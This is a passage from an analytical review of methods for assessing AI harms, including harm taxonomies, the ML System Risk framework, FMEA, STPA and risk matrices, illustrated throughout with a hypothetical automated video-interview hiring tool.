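There is less evidence about professionals. While teaching ethics at a prominent AI organisation, De Miguel Velazquez (2025, *Beyond Templates*) noticed that practitioners disagreed about what to worry about. Some talked about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, others about bias and overreliance on AI. De Miguel Velazquez argues that checklists and impact assessments often assume a shared understanding of harm, although personal experience, company norms and the media all influence what practitioners think of as harm.

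The paper, presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), is a research proposal and reports no findings. De Miguel Velazquez plans an online survey, interviews of 45 to 60 minutes and possibly focus groups, giving priority to people who work on safety evaluation or responsible AI. She would recruit influential professionals, partly through personal contacts. Recruiting this way could reveal what assumptions exist among them but not how common each one is.

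### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

An assessor who has thought of a harm may still record a measurable stand-in for it instead. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which an assessor can measure and an organisation can answer for. They argue that assessors construct impacts to stand in for harms. In an environmental assessment, for example, the impact might be the level of a pollutant in a river, while the harms are illness, ruined crops and the loss of a place to swim. For the interview tool, the ratio of two groups' selection rates is an impact, while the harm is what happens to a rejected applicant who can't pay the rent.

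Some substitution is unavoidable, because nobody can observe the rent problems of people who haven't applied yet. The danger is that assessors choose impacts for which good measures already exist. Metcalf and colleagues observe that much American research on algorithmic fairness concerns the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. They attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit their liability and agencies wanting to show compliance. An assessor of the interview tool would find many methods for comparing men with women, fewer for comparing regional accents, and hardly any for measuring humiliation.

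Safety testing may have a similar gap. De Miguel Velazquez reports that 69% of real-world AI harms in an earlier study arose in people's interactions with a system, but under 10% of safety evaluations examined such harms. Most evaluations test the model on its own. The interview tool's scoring model might do well on clean transcripts but still fail nervous people with bad webcams.

In 2018, Facebook had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. The consultants worked through internationally recognised rights, such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. One impact they recorded was that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee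 crisis, in which about 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

The other case is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It was meant to find children at risk of serious harm, but it predicted whether a child would be referred to the agency again and whether officials would place the child in foster care. Metcalf and colleagues discuss the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's criticism that these are actions by the community and the agency, not harms to the child. The tool could miss abuse that nobody reported and could reproduce any bias in earlier decisions about which families to report.

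The Myanmar case complicates the argument for clearer definitions. The consultants had a detailed and widely accepted list of human rights, but its categories were too far removed from what was happening to people. An employer could make the same mistake with the interview tool by defining "unequal selection rates" precisely but never asking rejected applicants how the process had affected them.

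Assessors also can't easily tell when the list of harms is complete. They might justify an assessment by saying that it found the tool's harms, but the assessment is the only evidence of what those harms are. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress. They think regulators can't end it by issuing a list, because regulators lack the necessary research, technical expertise and contact with affected communities, and that a company can't judge whether its own assessment is complete. They propose that regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected people agree on what to assess, and that somebody outside the company be able to demand changes.

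That would be a lot of work for one employer buying one interview tool. Consensus also wouldn't show that the list of harms is complete, since everyone involved might overlook the same one. Even an incomplete list from a regulator could be useful, though, if assessors had to treat it as a minimum and look for further harms themselves.

### Definitions that suit the assessor

If nobody else defines harm, the assessor's organisation can choose a definition that makes its own system look safe. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the term "legal endogeneity" from Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh for the way organisations construct the meaning of the laws that govern them. When a law uses an ambiguous word, companies develop their own procedures for complying with it, and those procedures gradually come to define what counts as compliance. The danger is greatest when a company both carries out the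 assessment and decides whether it is good enough.

Suppose the employer defines harm as unlawful discrimination, compares selection rates for men and women, and finds no difference. It can then truthfully report that it found no harm, although the recogniser still fails on regional accents and no rejected applicant can speak to a person. A student in Johnson and Heidari's study noticed a similar loophole in the Canadian questionnaire. Many of the safeguard questions were about whether a procedure existed, but the organisation could write the procedure itself, and the form did not specify what the procedure should contain.

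No one knows how often organisations exploit such openings. Metcalf and colleagues write that companies "may" come to set their own definitions, but they document no case of a company choosing a definition of harm to get a better result. The Canadian team that assessed Knockri interpreted "economic interests" in a way that favoured its project, but it published its reasons. The problem is hard to study and to prevent because an honest interpretation and a self-serving one can look identical on the form.

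Outside assessors have less incentive than developers to understate a system's risks, but they also have less information about it. Sherman and Eisenberg (2024), in *AI Risk Profiles*, profiled five well-known AI products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, without working with the vendors. They could therefore include damaging facts that a developer concerned for its reputation would have left out. But they acknowledge that a developer is likely to know more about its system's particular risks and to have test results that outsiders can't see.

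### Ready-made lists

An assessor can also start from an existing list of risks. The largest considered here is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes its current edition, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, such as discrimination and privacy. The Eticas taxonomy comes from a company that audits AI systems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) presented its third version in July 2026.

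| | MIT AI Risk Repository | Eticas taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 74 published frameworks | Experience with more than fifty systems in twelve sectors |
| Size | 1,725 risks in 24 subdomains | 70 subcategories in 10 categories |
| Main use | Finding and comparing risks | Planning tests of a particular system |
| Access | Free to copy and use | 32 of the 70 subcategories are public |

A long list corrects for the narrowness of individual frameworks. When the MIT team analysed 65 documents for an updated version of *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), the average document mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough mentioned 19. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, but unequal performance across groups in only 17%. The interview tool's trouble with accents belongs under unequal performance, so an assessor who relied on a single framework would probably have found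 no heading for it, though a careful assessor might still have thought of it under discrimination.

The subdomain definitions on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page would help the interview tool's assessor identify some of the relevant harms. The definitions of privacy and lack of transparency would lead the assessor to consider whether someone could leak the videos or infer sensitive facts from them, and whether applicants can learn why the tool rejected them. Other subdomains, such as weapons development, are irrelevant to this tool. Humiliation has no obvious place among the subdomains. The closest match is loss of human agency, which includes people feeling disempowered. The word "humiliating" appears only in connection with malicious imagery.

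Galdon Clavell and colleagues think the MIT list is too long for planning an audit and mixes different kinds of entry. It lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity among developers together, but only discriminatory outcomes are a harm, and the other two are possible causes. An assessor who copied all three onto the interview tool's form might count one problem three times.

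Eticas separates risks from the ways in which they show themselves. One published entry covers systematically worse outcomes for protected groups, and names four ways in which they can occur. For the interview tool, these could be:

- an unusually high rejection rate for older women that is invisible in the figures for women or for older people (intersectional unfairness);
- spoken questions that a deaf applicant cannot answer (an accessibility barrier);
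- more transcription errors for some groups than for others (a disparity in the quality of service);
- fewer places in the next round for some groups (unequal allocation of opportunity).

The company splits a risk into two entries if testing it requires two methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. This makes the list practical but ties the choice of harms to the available tests, a problem Metcalf and colleagues warn about. The definitions of the eight public categories don't clearly cover an applicant who finds the whole process degrading. A category for human autonomy exists but is not yet public.

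The choice of categories also matters. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that a résumé-screening tool calls for four categories: bias, privacy, governance and transparency. An assessor who used the same four for the interview tool would leave out reliability. Transcription errors would then count if they fell mainly on a protected group, but might go unnoticed if they affected applicants at random.

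Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their list with the twelve risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. They found that the list covered seven directly and four partially, and had no category for intellectual property. They also declare their commercial interest, since Eticas sells audits and keeps much of its method private. An employer could use the public entries to draw up its list of harms, but would have to design most of the tests itself or pay somebody who already has them.

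### What lists miss, and the case for an abstract idea of risk

A list can prompt an assessor, as the forms prompted the students, but an assessor who has worked through 24 headings may feel the job is done.

Rowe and colleagues tested the MIT list against complaints on Reddit. They used a language model to sort posts from January 2025 to June 2026 into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without reference to any existing list. Their scheme fully covered 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. It also included harms they could not find in the MIT list, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the burdens of adopting AI at work too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

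Some of this difference is a matter of detail. Grief over an AI companion, for instance, could fit under MIT's heading for emotional dependence on AI, though an assessor reading that heading might not think of grief. The posts are also an imperfect record of harm. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and in a check of 100 posts, only 70% of those the model had flagged as describing AI harms did. Classification was difficult even with a finished list. Two researchers independently checked the model's labels for 60 posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time.

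Lists of harms also go out of date. Rowe and colleagues found that complaints about AI agents taking actions their users had not approved rose steeply in early 2026, as such agents came into wide use. Eticas has retired 25 subcategories over the life of its taxonomy and added a category for agents. An employer that assessed the interview tool with a list from 2023 would need to assess the tool again if the vendor let it contact applicants or search for them online.

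Records of past incidents can help keep a list of harms up to date. For *What's Privacy Good for?*, the lead author linked 12 incidents from a database of AI incidents in education and employment to privacy harms, 8 to inaccuracy and 3 to stereotyping. These counts are a reason to consider the interview tool's recordings as well as its decisions. But they are a poor guide to how common each harm is, because a school's misuse of face recognition is more likely to make the news than a biased rejection the applicant never learns about.

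Sherman and Eisenberg, who work for the AI governance company Credo AI, argue that abstraction is useful because the people who decide whether to deploy a system have different backgrounds but already share the idea of risk. Managers weigh the risk of bad events against benefits, regulators set duties according to risk, and engineers can treat it as the expected value of bad outcomes. Only the engineers would be able to follow a more technical vocabulary.

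Sherman and Eisenberg's own scheme has just nine categories, including fairness, privacy, security and legal compliance. They accept some overlap between categories because they would rather capture a risk twice than miss it. In their example, a discriminatory credit-scoring system raises problems of fairness, compliance and effects on society. A discriminatory interview tool would raise the same problems, and the overlap could help, since the employer's lawyer might look only under compliance and an advocate for applicants only under fairness.

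They acknowledge that finding the specific ways in which a system could cause harm depends on expert judgement, "with significant latitude for subjectivity", and they think the profiler's relationship with the developer may influence the result more than anything else. Their own profiles emphasised risks that had received public attention in recent months, so the same product might have had a different profile a year later. They recommend involving several people with different views of risk, and expect common scenarios and thresholds to emerge as the field matures.

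Their defence is strongest for communication. If a profile of the interview tool has a mark beside "Fairness & Bias", the employer's lawyer, the vendor's engineer and a regulator all know there is something to discuss. But they can't tell whether they agree about it until somebody writes underneath that the recogniser mishears people with a regional accent, and that those people may lose the chance of a job.

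## Tracing each harm to a part of the system

An assessor who writes "discrimination" on the form for the interview tool still has to trace how it would happen. In the invented figures used earlier, the tool wrongly rejected 20% of qualified applicants with a regional accent and 5% of everyone else. Suppose the speech recogniser garbles an important answer for 30% of the people with the accent, and half of those fall below the pass mark as a result. That would explain the whole gap of 15 percentage points. An engineer can check the two numbers separately. The employer can reduce the first by buying a better recogniser, or the second by having a person listen to applicants who narrowly fail.

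If the gap came from the scoring model instead, a better recogniser would not close it. Tan and colleagues argue that an organisation needs to connect harms to particular development choices before it can deal with the problems an assessment finds. They say earlier impact assessments mostly focused on discrimination or did not make these connections, and they propose the Machine Learning System Risk framework as an alternative.

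### The Machine Learning System Risk framework

The framework divides risks into two orders. A first-order risk is a way the system can fail because of choices in its purpose, design, data or code. A second-order risk is a harm in the world that follows from such a failure. Tan and colleagues started from the harms that earlier writers had attributed to algorithms and added risks from software engineering. They then drew on machine learning research, news reports of incidents and their own professional experience. They identified nine first-order risks, each affected by two to ten factors.

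| First-order risk | Where the trouble comes from | Some contributing factors | Example in the interview tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The intended use itself | How much the decisions matter, which groups they affect, whether people can opt out | Applicants cannot get the job without using the tool |
| Misapplication | Uses the makers did not intend | Ability to prevent, detect and stop misuse | A manager uses it to decide promotions |
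| Algorithm | An unsuitable model or training method | Accuracy, computing cost, explainability | Nobody can explain a low score |
| Training and validation data | The data for building and checking the model | Representation of groups, quality, personal information | Few recordings of people with the accent |
| Robustness | Noisy, unusual or hostile inputs | Variety of conditions, ability to recover | A cheap microphone distorts the answers |
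| Design | The way developers model the task and build the other components | Modelling choices, preparation of inputs, expertise and diversity of the team | The scoring model learns to predict the wrong thing |
| Implementation | Errors in the code | Reliability of outside software, testing | A bug cuts off the end of long answers |
| Control | Difficulty of stopping or overriding the system | Level of autonomy, manual overrides | No recruiter can reverse a rejection |
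| Emergent behaviour | Behaviour the system learns after deployment | Type of task, number of systems that interact | The model keeps adjusting itself to the people it let through |

The second-order risks are safety, discrimination, security, privacy, environmental harm and damage to the organisation. Tan and colleagues also mention "other ethical risks", such as manipulation and dehumanisation, but do not link these to particular first-order risks.

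### Two paths to a wrongful rejection

One path for the interview tool starts with the training data:

1. The vendor trains the speech recogniser on recordings that include few people with the regional accent. This is a data risk, and the contributing factor is poor representation of a group.
2. An applicant with the accent says "I managed the rota", and the recogniser writes "I managed the road".
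3. The scoring model finds no evidence that the applicant has organised staff, and gives a low score.
4. The score is below the pass mark, so the rule rejects the applicant. No recruiter reads the transcript or watches the video, which is a control risk.
5. The applicant loses the chance of a job. The same thing happens to other people with the accent, so the second-order risk is discrimination. If they sue, the employer also suffers organisational harm.

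Another path starts with a design choice:

1. The vendor wants the scoring model to recognise good communicators but has no direct measure of good communication. It trains the model to predict the ratings that recruiters gave past applicants.
2. Those recruiters tended to prefer people who talked at length, so the model learns to reward long answers.
3. An applicant gives short, accurate answers, and the recogniser transcribes every word correctly.
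4. The model gives a low score, and the rule rejects the applicant.
5. The applicant loses the chance of a job, just as the person with the accent did.

Tan and colleagues cite a similar case in education. Research found that the automated essay grader for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, favoured longer words and essays over relevant content.

The two paths need different tests. An engineer could check the first by comparing the recogniser's transcripts with human ones for each accent, and could check the second by padding an answer with empty phrases to see whether the score rises. More recordings of the accent would not help the applicant who gives short answers.

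The second path also shows a gap in the framework. People who give short answers are not a demographic or social group, so rejecting them is not obviously discrimination. Safety risk covers physical and psychological injury, and organisational risk covers the employer's losses. The second-order risks therefore include no separate heading for wrongly denying somebody a job, although this is one of the most ordinary harms the tool could do. An assessor would have to put it under "other ethical risks", for which the framework has no path.

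### Testing the links

Tan and colleagues write that dividing risks into two orders lets practitioners "safely exclude" a second-order risk if the system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk behind it. This would save an assessor a lot of work, but it is safe only if the list of links between the two orders is complete. The framework's summary lists the "common" first-order risks behind each second-order risk, which suggests that there are others.

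| Second-order risk | Harm | First-order risks without a listed link |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Physical or psychological injury | None |
| Discrimination | Stereotyping, or worse performance for some groups | Implementation, emergent behaviour |
| Security | Harm from a deliberate attack | Misapplication, algorithm, control, emergent behaviour |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal information through the system | Misapplication, robustness, implementation, emergent behaviour |
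| Environmental | Damage to the natural environment | Misapplication, data, robustness, control, emergent behaviour |
| Organisational | Financial loss or damage to reputation | None |

Some of the missing links contradict the rest of the paper. Tan and colleagues' main example of emergent behaviour is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and picked up racist behaviour within a day, yet they don't link emergent behaviour to discrimination. They also name robustness as a factor in environmental harm from wrong predictions, but leave it out of the environmental links. Bugs can also cause discrimination. For example, if a faulty update made the interview tool treat a long pause as the end of an answer, it would cut off applicants who stammer.

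The exclusion rule would do little damage if assessors applied it strictly, because they could hardly ever use it. Every second-order risk is linked to both application and design risk, and it is hard to imagine a system with neither. But an assessor may judge the linked risks low enough to ignore, since the framework has no cut-off for "low enough". It is safer to treat a link as a reason to look for a harm, and to keep looking even where there is no link.

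The framework also has no rule for choosing between causes that overlap. Under data risk, Tan and colleagues discuss speech recognition that works poorly for minority dialects. Their summary, however, lists poor performance for dialect speakers as an example of algorithm risk and poor performance for second-language speakers as an example of robustness risk. The interview tool's trouble with accents could fit under any of the three. An assessor who chose "data" might ask for more recordings, while one who chose "robustness" might require the tool to detect unfamiliar speech and call a recruiter.

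Application risk fits poorly among the first-order risks because it already includes how serious the consequences are. Even a hiring tool that never made a mistake would carry application risk, since jobs matter to people and applicants may be unable to opt out. An assessor who rates application risk high because jobs are at stake, and then rates discrimination severe for the same reason, has counted the stakes twice. The overlap also weakens Tan and colleagues' claim that dealing with first-order risks will "naturally mitigate" second-order ones, because the employer can offer a human interview instead but can't change how much the job matters to applicants.

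The assessor still has to consider how the employer will use the tool. But they could avoid most of the double counting by using the factors about consequences only to judge severity, and the rest of the framework to look for causes.

Finally, the framework has no scales or cut-offs, and for some factors it is unclear which direction is safer. Tan and colleagues describe a property company that lost more than $420 million after its automated system bought over 6,000 houses despite inaccurate price forecasts. A competitor that used human supervision was relatively unharmed. But they warn that supervision can also increase control risk by making it harder to work out who is responsible as a situation unfolds. If the employer asked a recruiter to supervise the interview tool, one assessor could cite the framework to lower the control-risk rating and another could cite it to raise the rating.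 Tan and colleagues recommend mapping the paths first, then using conventional methods to estimate the size of each risk.

### Working up from failures

Safety engineers have older methods for tracing harms, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), and Ford introduced it to the car industry in the 1970s. The analyst lists what each component or step is supposed to do and how it could fail, then identifies each failure's effect, its cause and any means of detecting it. The analyst also scores the failures to decide which to deal with first.

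One function of the interview tool is to turn speech into text. The recogniser could produce nothing, miss some words, or add words from a television in the background. The analyst would start from each failure and trace its effect on the applicant, which should lead fairly easily to the accent problem.

The model's preference for long answers is easier to miss, because every component does what its developers trained or programmed it to do. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) presents a simplified FMEA of a medical system that attributes faulty predictions to hardware failure, an unstable model or improper input. None of these causes covers a stable model that judges a perfect transcript by the wrong standard. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a newer version of FMEA for AI, with a longer list that includes failures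 in human and organisational processes and shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue such as length. An analyst with that list would at least have a reason to run the padding test.

### Working down from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts at the other end. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook, building on Leveson's earlier theory of accidents. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of component failures. Applied briefly to the interview tool, it has four steps:

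1. The assessor states the losses to prevent. Here they are a qualified applicant's chance of a job, the applicant's dignity, and the employer's chance to hire a good candidate. The assessor then identifies hazards that could lead to them, such as a score that does not reflect what the applicant can do.
2. The assessor draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The vendor updates the recogniser and scoring model, the hiring manager sets the pass mark, and the rule lets applicants through or rejects them. Other arrows show the information that comes back to each controller.
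3. For each control action, the assessor looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. The assessor looks for circumstances, called loss scenarios, that could bring about each unsafe action.

The third and fourth steps might give these results for the manager's control of the pass mark:

| Problem with the action | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
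|---|---|---|
| Missing | The manager never sets a mark and uses the vendor's default | The manager assumes the vendor adjusted the default for this job |
| Wrong | The manager sets the mark so high that one misheard answer decides the result | The manager sees scores but no transcripts |
| Badly timed | The manager adjusts the mark weeks after an update changes the scores | The vendor does not announce its updates |
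| In force too long | The manager keeps a high mark from a busy month when few people are applying | Nobody has set a date to review it |

An analyst who went through the software component by component might never consider these scenarios, because they involve a manager's beliefs and a vendor's habits. The diagram also shows that the manager learns how successful applicants do in the next round, but not how the rejected ones would have done, so neither kind of wrongful rejection would appear in the employer's figures. A possible remedy is to send a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to the next round and see how they perform.

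Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems* and tried it on three systems, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. They point out that the model could perform acceptably in an audit of the model alone, but a doctor might still misread its warning and make a wrong diagnosis. An analyst can work back through the diagram to tell whether the problem lies in the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the model, or a combination of these.

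But STPA depends on the losses the assessor states at the start. If the employer listed only missed hires, the analysis could be thorough and still ignore the applicant's dignity. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend listing four to six losses and never more than ten. Their worked example, for a program called COMPAS that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, lists four: the vendor's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. A defendant's liberty could come under "justice", but the list does not name it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the method can't force an analyst to be thorough, but argue that an explicit list at least lets others see and challenge what was left out. That helps only if someone with an interest in the missing loss sees the list.

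Software can make the list much longer. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses to find hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then designed safeguards for three of the 50, so somebody still has to decide which hazards deserve attention.

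*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes another tool, which creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and way of being unsafe, then uses a language model to fill the slots. This prevents the user from skipping a combination, but the user still has to supply the control actions. If the user forgot that the vendor can update the recogniser, the tool could fill every slot and still miss the third row of the table above.

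### What practitioners thought of the two methods

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about how they manage social and ethical risks. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewer introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and the discussion of each method took about ten.

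The practitioners had no common definition of social and ethical risk. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm while engineers often think in terms of failure, which is close to the difference between STPA and FMEA. Practitioners also found it hard to connect the risks they identified to parts of the system. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. The second step of STPA requires such a model.

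They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work more structure. FMEA resembled exercises that some of them already did, but they noticed that it did not make them think systematically about how people interact with a system. Some also doubted that they could divide a large model into functions. They liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, but they expected it to require more training and cooperation between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked. They also asked how far an analysis should protect the company rather than users or society. Neither method includes a rule for this, so an employer that uses one still has to decide whose harms count.

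These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of whom worked at large multinational companies. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners wanted a more systematic way to trace harms, but interviews can't show whether either method would find more harms.

### Trials on machine learning systems

A year later, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to software that generates images from written prompts. The study covered three stages: how developers prepare the training data, how they combine several models into a product, and how an artist uses the product. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, for a total of 47 each. Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

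Twelve of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications, so FMEA is not limited to technical faults. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA also showed problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethics might send their data-filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

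The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because the lists were not meant to be complete and the same person led every analysis, so ideas from one method could have influenced the other. Rismani and colleagues also warn that the results can change drastically depending on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

Much of the other work concerns physical accidents. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems that learn, and compares the original method with an extended one by applying both to an emergency braking system. Hong and colleagues found that outside such traditional safety-critical fields, most studies only discussed how hazard analysis might be used.

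One exception is *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), which adapts an older top-down method, preliminary hazard analysis, to look for unfairness. Three analysts first applied it to an invented hiring process in which software ranks candidates and a recruiter chooses whom to interview. They found eight hazards, including unbalanced data in the ranking software and recruiters who rely too much on its rankings.

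Broccia and colleagues then studied real recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a university school with about 150. Two analysts separately marked possible hazards on a printed diagram of each process. They kept the hazards that both had found and discussed the others until they agreed. They found hazards in up to 27% of a process's elements, and the human resources staff who took part confirmed that the hazards were relevant.

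Those staff were one director at the manufacturer and two specialists at the school. They could judge whether a hazard was realistic in their organisation. No rejected applicants took part, though they might have noticed other hazards. The consensus gives an employer a single list to act on, but readers would need the separate markings to see how much the two analysts had disagreed.

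## Rating severity and likelihood

An employer that has found fifty hazards in its interview tool can't deal with all of them before launch. To decide which to deal with first, the assessor has to combine the likelihood of each harm with its severity. Decision theory has a formula for this, but many organisations use a grid of ratings instead.

### Expected damage

The formula multiplies the probability of each scenario by the damage it would do, and adds up the results:

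R = Σ pᵢdᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and dᵢ is the damage if it happens. Suppose the employer's lawyers see a 1-in-20 chance each year of a discrimination claim over the interview tool, and expect such a claim to cost €200,000. The expected damage is 0.05 × €200,000, or €10,000 a year. The employer will pay nothing in most years and €200,000 in a year with a claim, but the average over many years is €10,000 a year.

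An early application to machine learning came from Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*. They worked at Volkswagen and a company called Neurocat, and their main example was choosing a vision system for a self-driving car. Their method has four steps:

1. The assessor describes the conditions in which the model will work. For the car, these might be city streets with regular fog and rain, and a 0.1% chance that somebody has altered a street sign to fool the model.
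2. The assessor runs the model on many examples of each condition.
3. A loss function converts each output into an amount of damage. Missing a pedestrian in the car's possible path should count for more than missing one where the car can't drive.
4. The assessor averages the damage within each condition, weights each average by how common the condition is, and adds them up.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried this on 20 image classifiers, which they tested with rain, fog, changes in brightness and deliberate attacks. But they counted every changed classification as the same loss and weighted the tests equally in the final average. They left "meaningful loss functions" for particular applications to later work, although creating them is the difficult part for a hiring tool.

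Suppose 10,000 qualified people a year apply to a large employer. The tool wrongly rejects 4% of the 8,000 native speakers, or 320 people, and 10% of the 2,000 others, or 200 people. If each wrongful rejection counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%, which corresponds to 520 people a year.

The formula works with either 520 lost chances of a job or €10,000 in legal costs, so the assessor has to choose between them. An assessor who valued each lost chance at only €1,000 would get €520,000 a year, 52 times the employer's expected legal costs.

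### The risk matrix

Assessors often lack the figures for such a calculation. A risk matrix lets them use ratings instead. It is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, each usually rated on a scale of about five points. The assessor looks up the cell where the two ratings meet.

In some matrices, each cell contains the product of the severity and likelihood ratings, so the values in a five-by-five matrix run from 1 to 25. Others use words for both ratings. In a matrix from the University of Warwick, an "unlikely" harm of "extreme" severity is a moderate risk, and so is an "extremely likely" harm of "superficial" severity. Each risk level comes with an instruction. For example, a very low risk needs no action, while a moderate one needs further control measures.

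The ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ratings lacks the clear meaning of multiplying a probability by a sum of money. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* illustrates three ways of filling in the cells: multiplying the ratings, adding them, and multiplying the midpoints of the categories. The choice can change the ranking. A harm rated 5 and 1 ranks below a harm rated 2 and 3 if the ratings are multiplied (5 against 6), but above it if they are added (6 against 5).

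Some versions for AI include a third rating, for how well the organisation controls the risk. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, suggest the formula

score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

with each rating from 1 to 5. A harm that scores 15 before controls would drop to 6 if the controls rate 3. The formula behaves oddly at both ends of the control scale. Controls that rate 5 bring any risk down to zero, however severe the harm, and controls with the worst possible rating still take a fifth off the score.

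### One tool, three scores

Suppose the employer asks three teams to rate the interview tool on a five-by-five matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood. All three have the figures above. The form labels the points of the severity scale "limited", "minor", "moderate", "significant" and "catastrophic", without defining them.

Team A takes risk to mean the employer's own losses. A claim is unlikely in any one year, and €200,000 is a minor sum for a company of this size. Team B counts wrongful rejections, which are certain to happen, and rates the lost chance of a job as a moderate harm. Team C counts the same harm as Team B but reserves the upper part of the scale for injuries and deaths, so it rates a lost chance as minor.

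| Team | Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The employer's legal costs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | Wrongful rejection of applicants | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C | Wrongful rejection of applicants | 5 | 2 | 10 |

If the employer launches systems that score below 8, reviews those that score from 8 to 14 and holds back the rest, the three teams have recommended three different decisions, even though they agree on every fact and made no arithmetic mistakes.

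The 11-point gap between Teams A and B comes from the definition of risk, because the two teams are rating different harms. The 5-point gap between Teams B and C comes from the lack of anchors on the severity scale. Each gap needs its own remedy. If the form stated that harm to applicants counts, Team A would have to rate wrongful rejections too, but B and C would still disagree. If the form explained what "moderate" means, B and C could agree, but Team A could apply the explanation correctly to legal costs and still get 4.

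In practice the two effects are harder to separate. If Team A switched from rating lawsuits to rating wrongful rejections, but read the severity scale as Team C does, its score would rise by 6 points instead of 11. All of that rise would come from likelihood, because lawsuits are rare and this tool wrongly rejects about ten people a week. Changing which harm is rated can therefore change the likelihood rating more than the severity rating.

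The form also doesn't specify whether to rate likelihood per year or per applicant. Teams B and C both happened to rate the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year. They could equally have rated the chance that a particular qualified applicant is wrongly rejected, which is 5.2% and might deserve only a 2. Team B's score would then have been 6, low enough to launch.

### Errors built into the grid

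A matrix can rank risks wrongly even if everyone reads the scales the same way. Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%.

One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. Suppose a likelihood of 3 means a chance of 1–5% a year, a likelihood of 4 means 5–25%, and a severity of 3 means a cost between €100,000 and €1 million. The employer is considering three possible losses:

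| Possible loss | Chance in a year | Cost | Matrix score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute with the vendor | 6% | €110,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | €6,600 |
| Data protection fine | 24% | €900,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 | €216,000 |
| Theft of the stored videos | 4% | €900,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | €36,000 |

The dispute and the fine get the same score, although the fine's expected damage is about 33 times as large. The theft scores lower than the dispute, although the theft's expected damage is more than five times as large.

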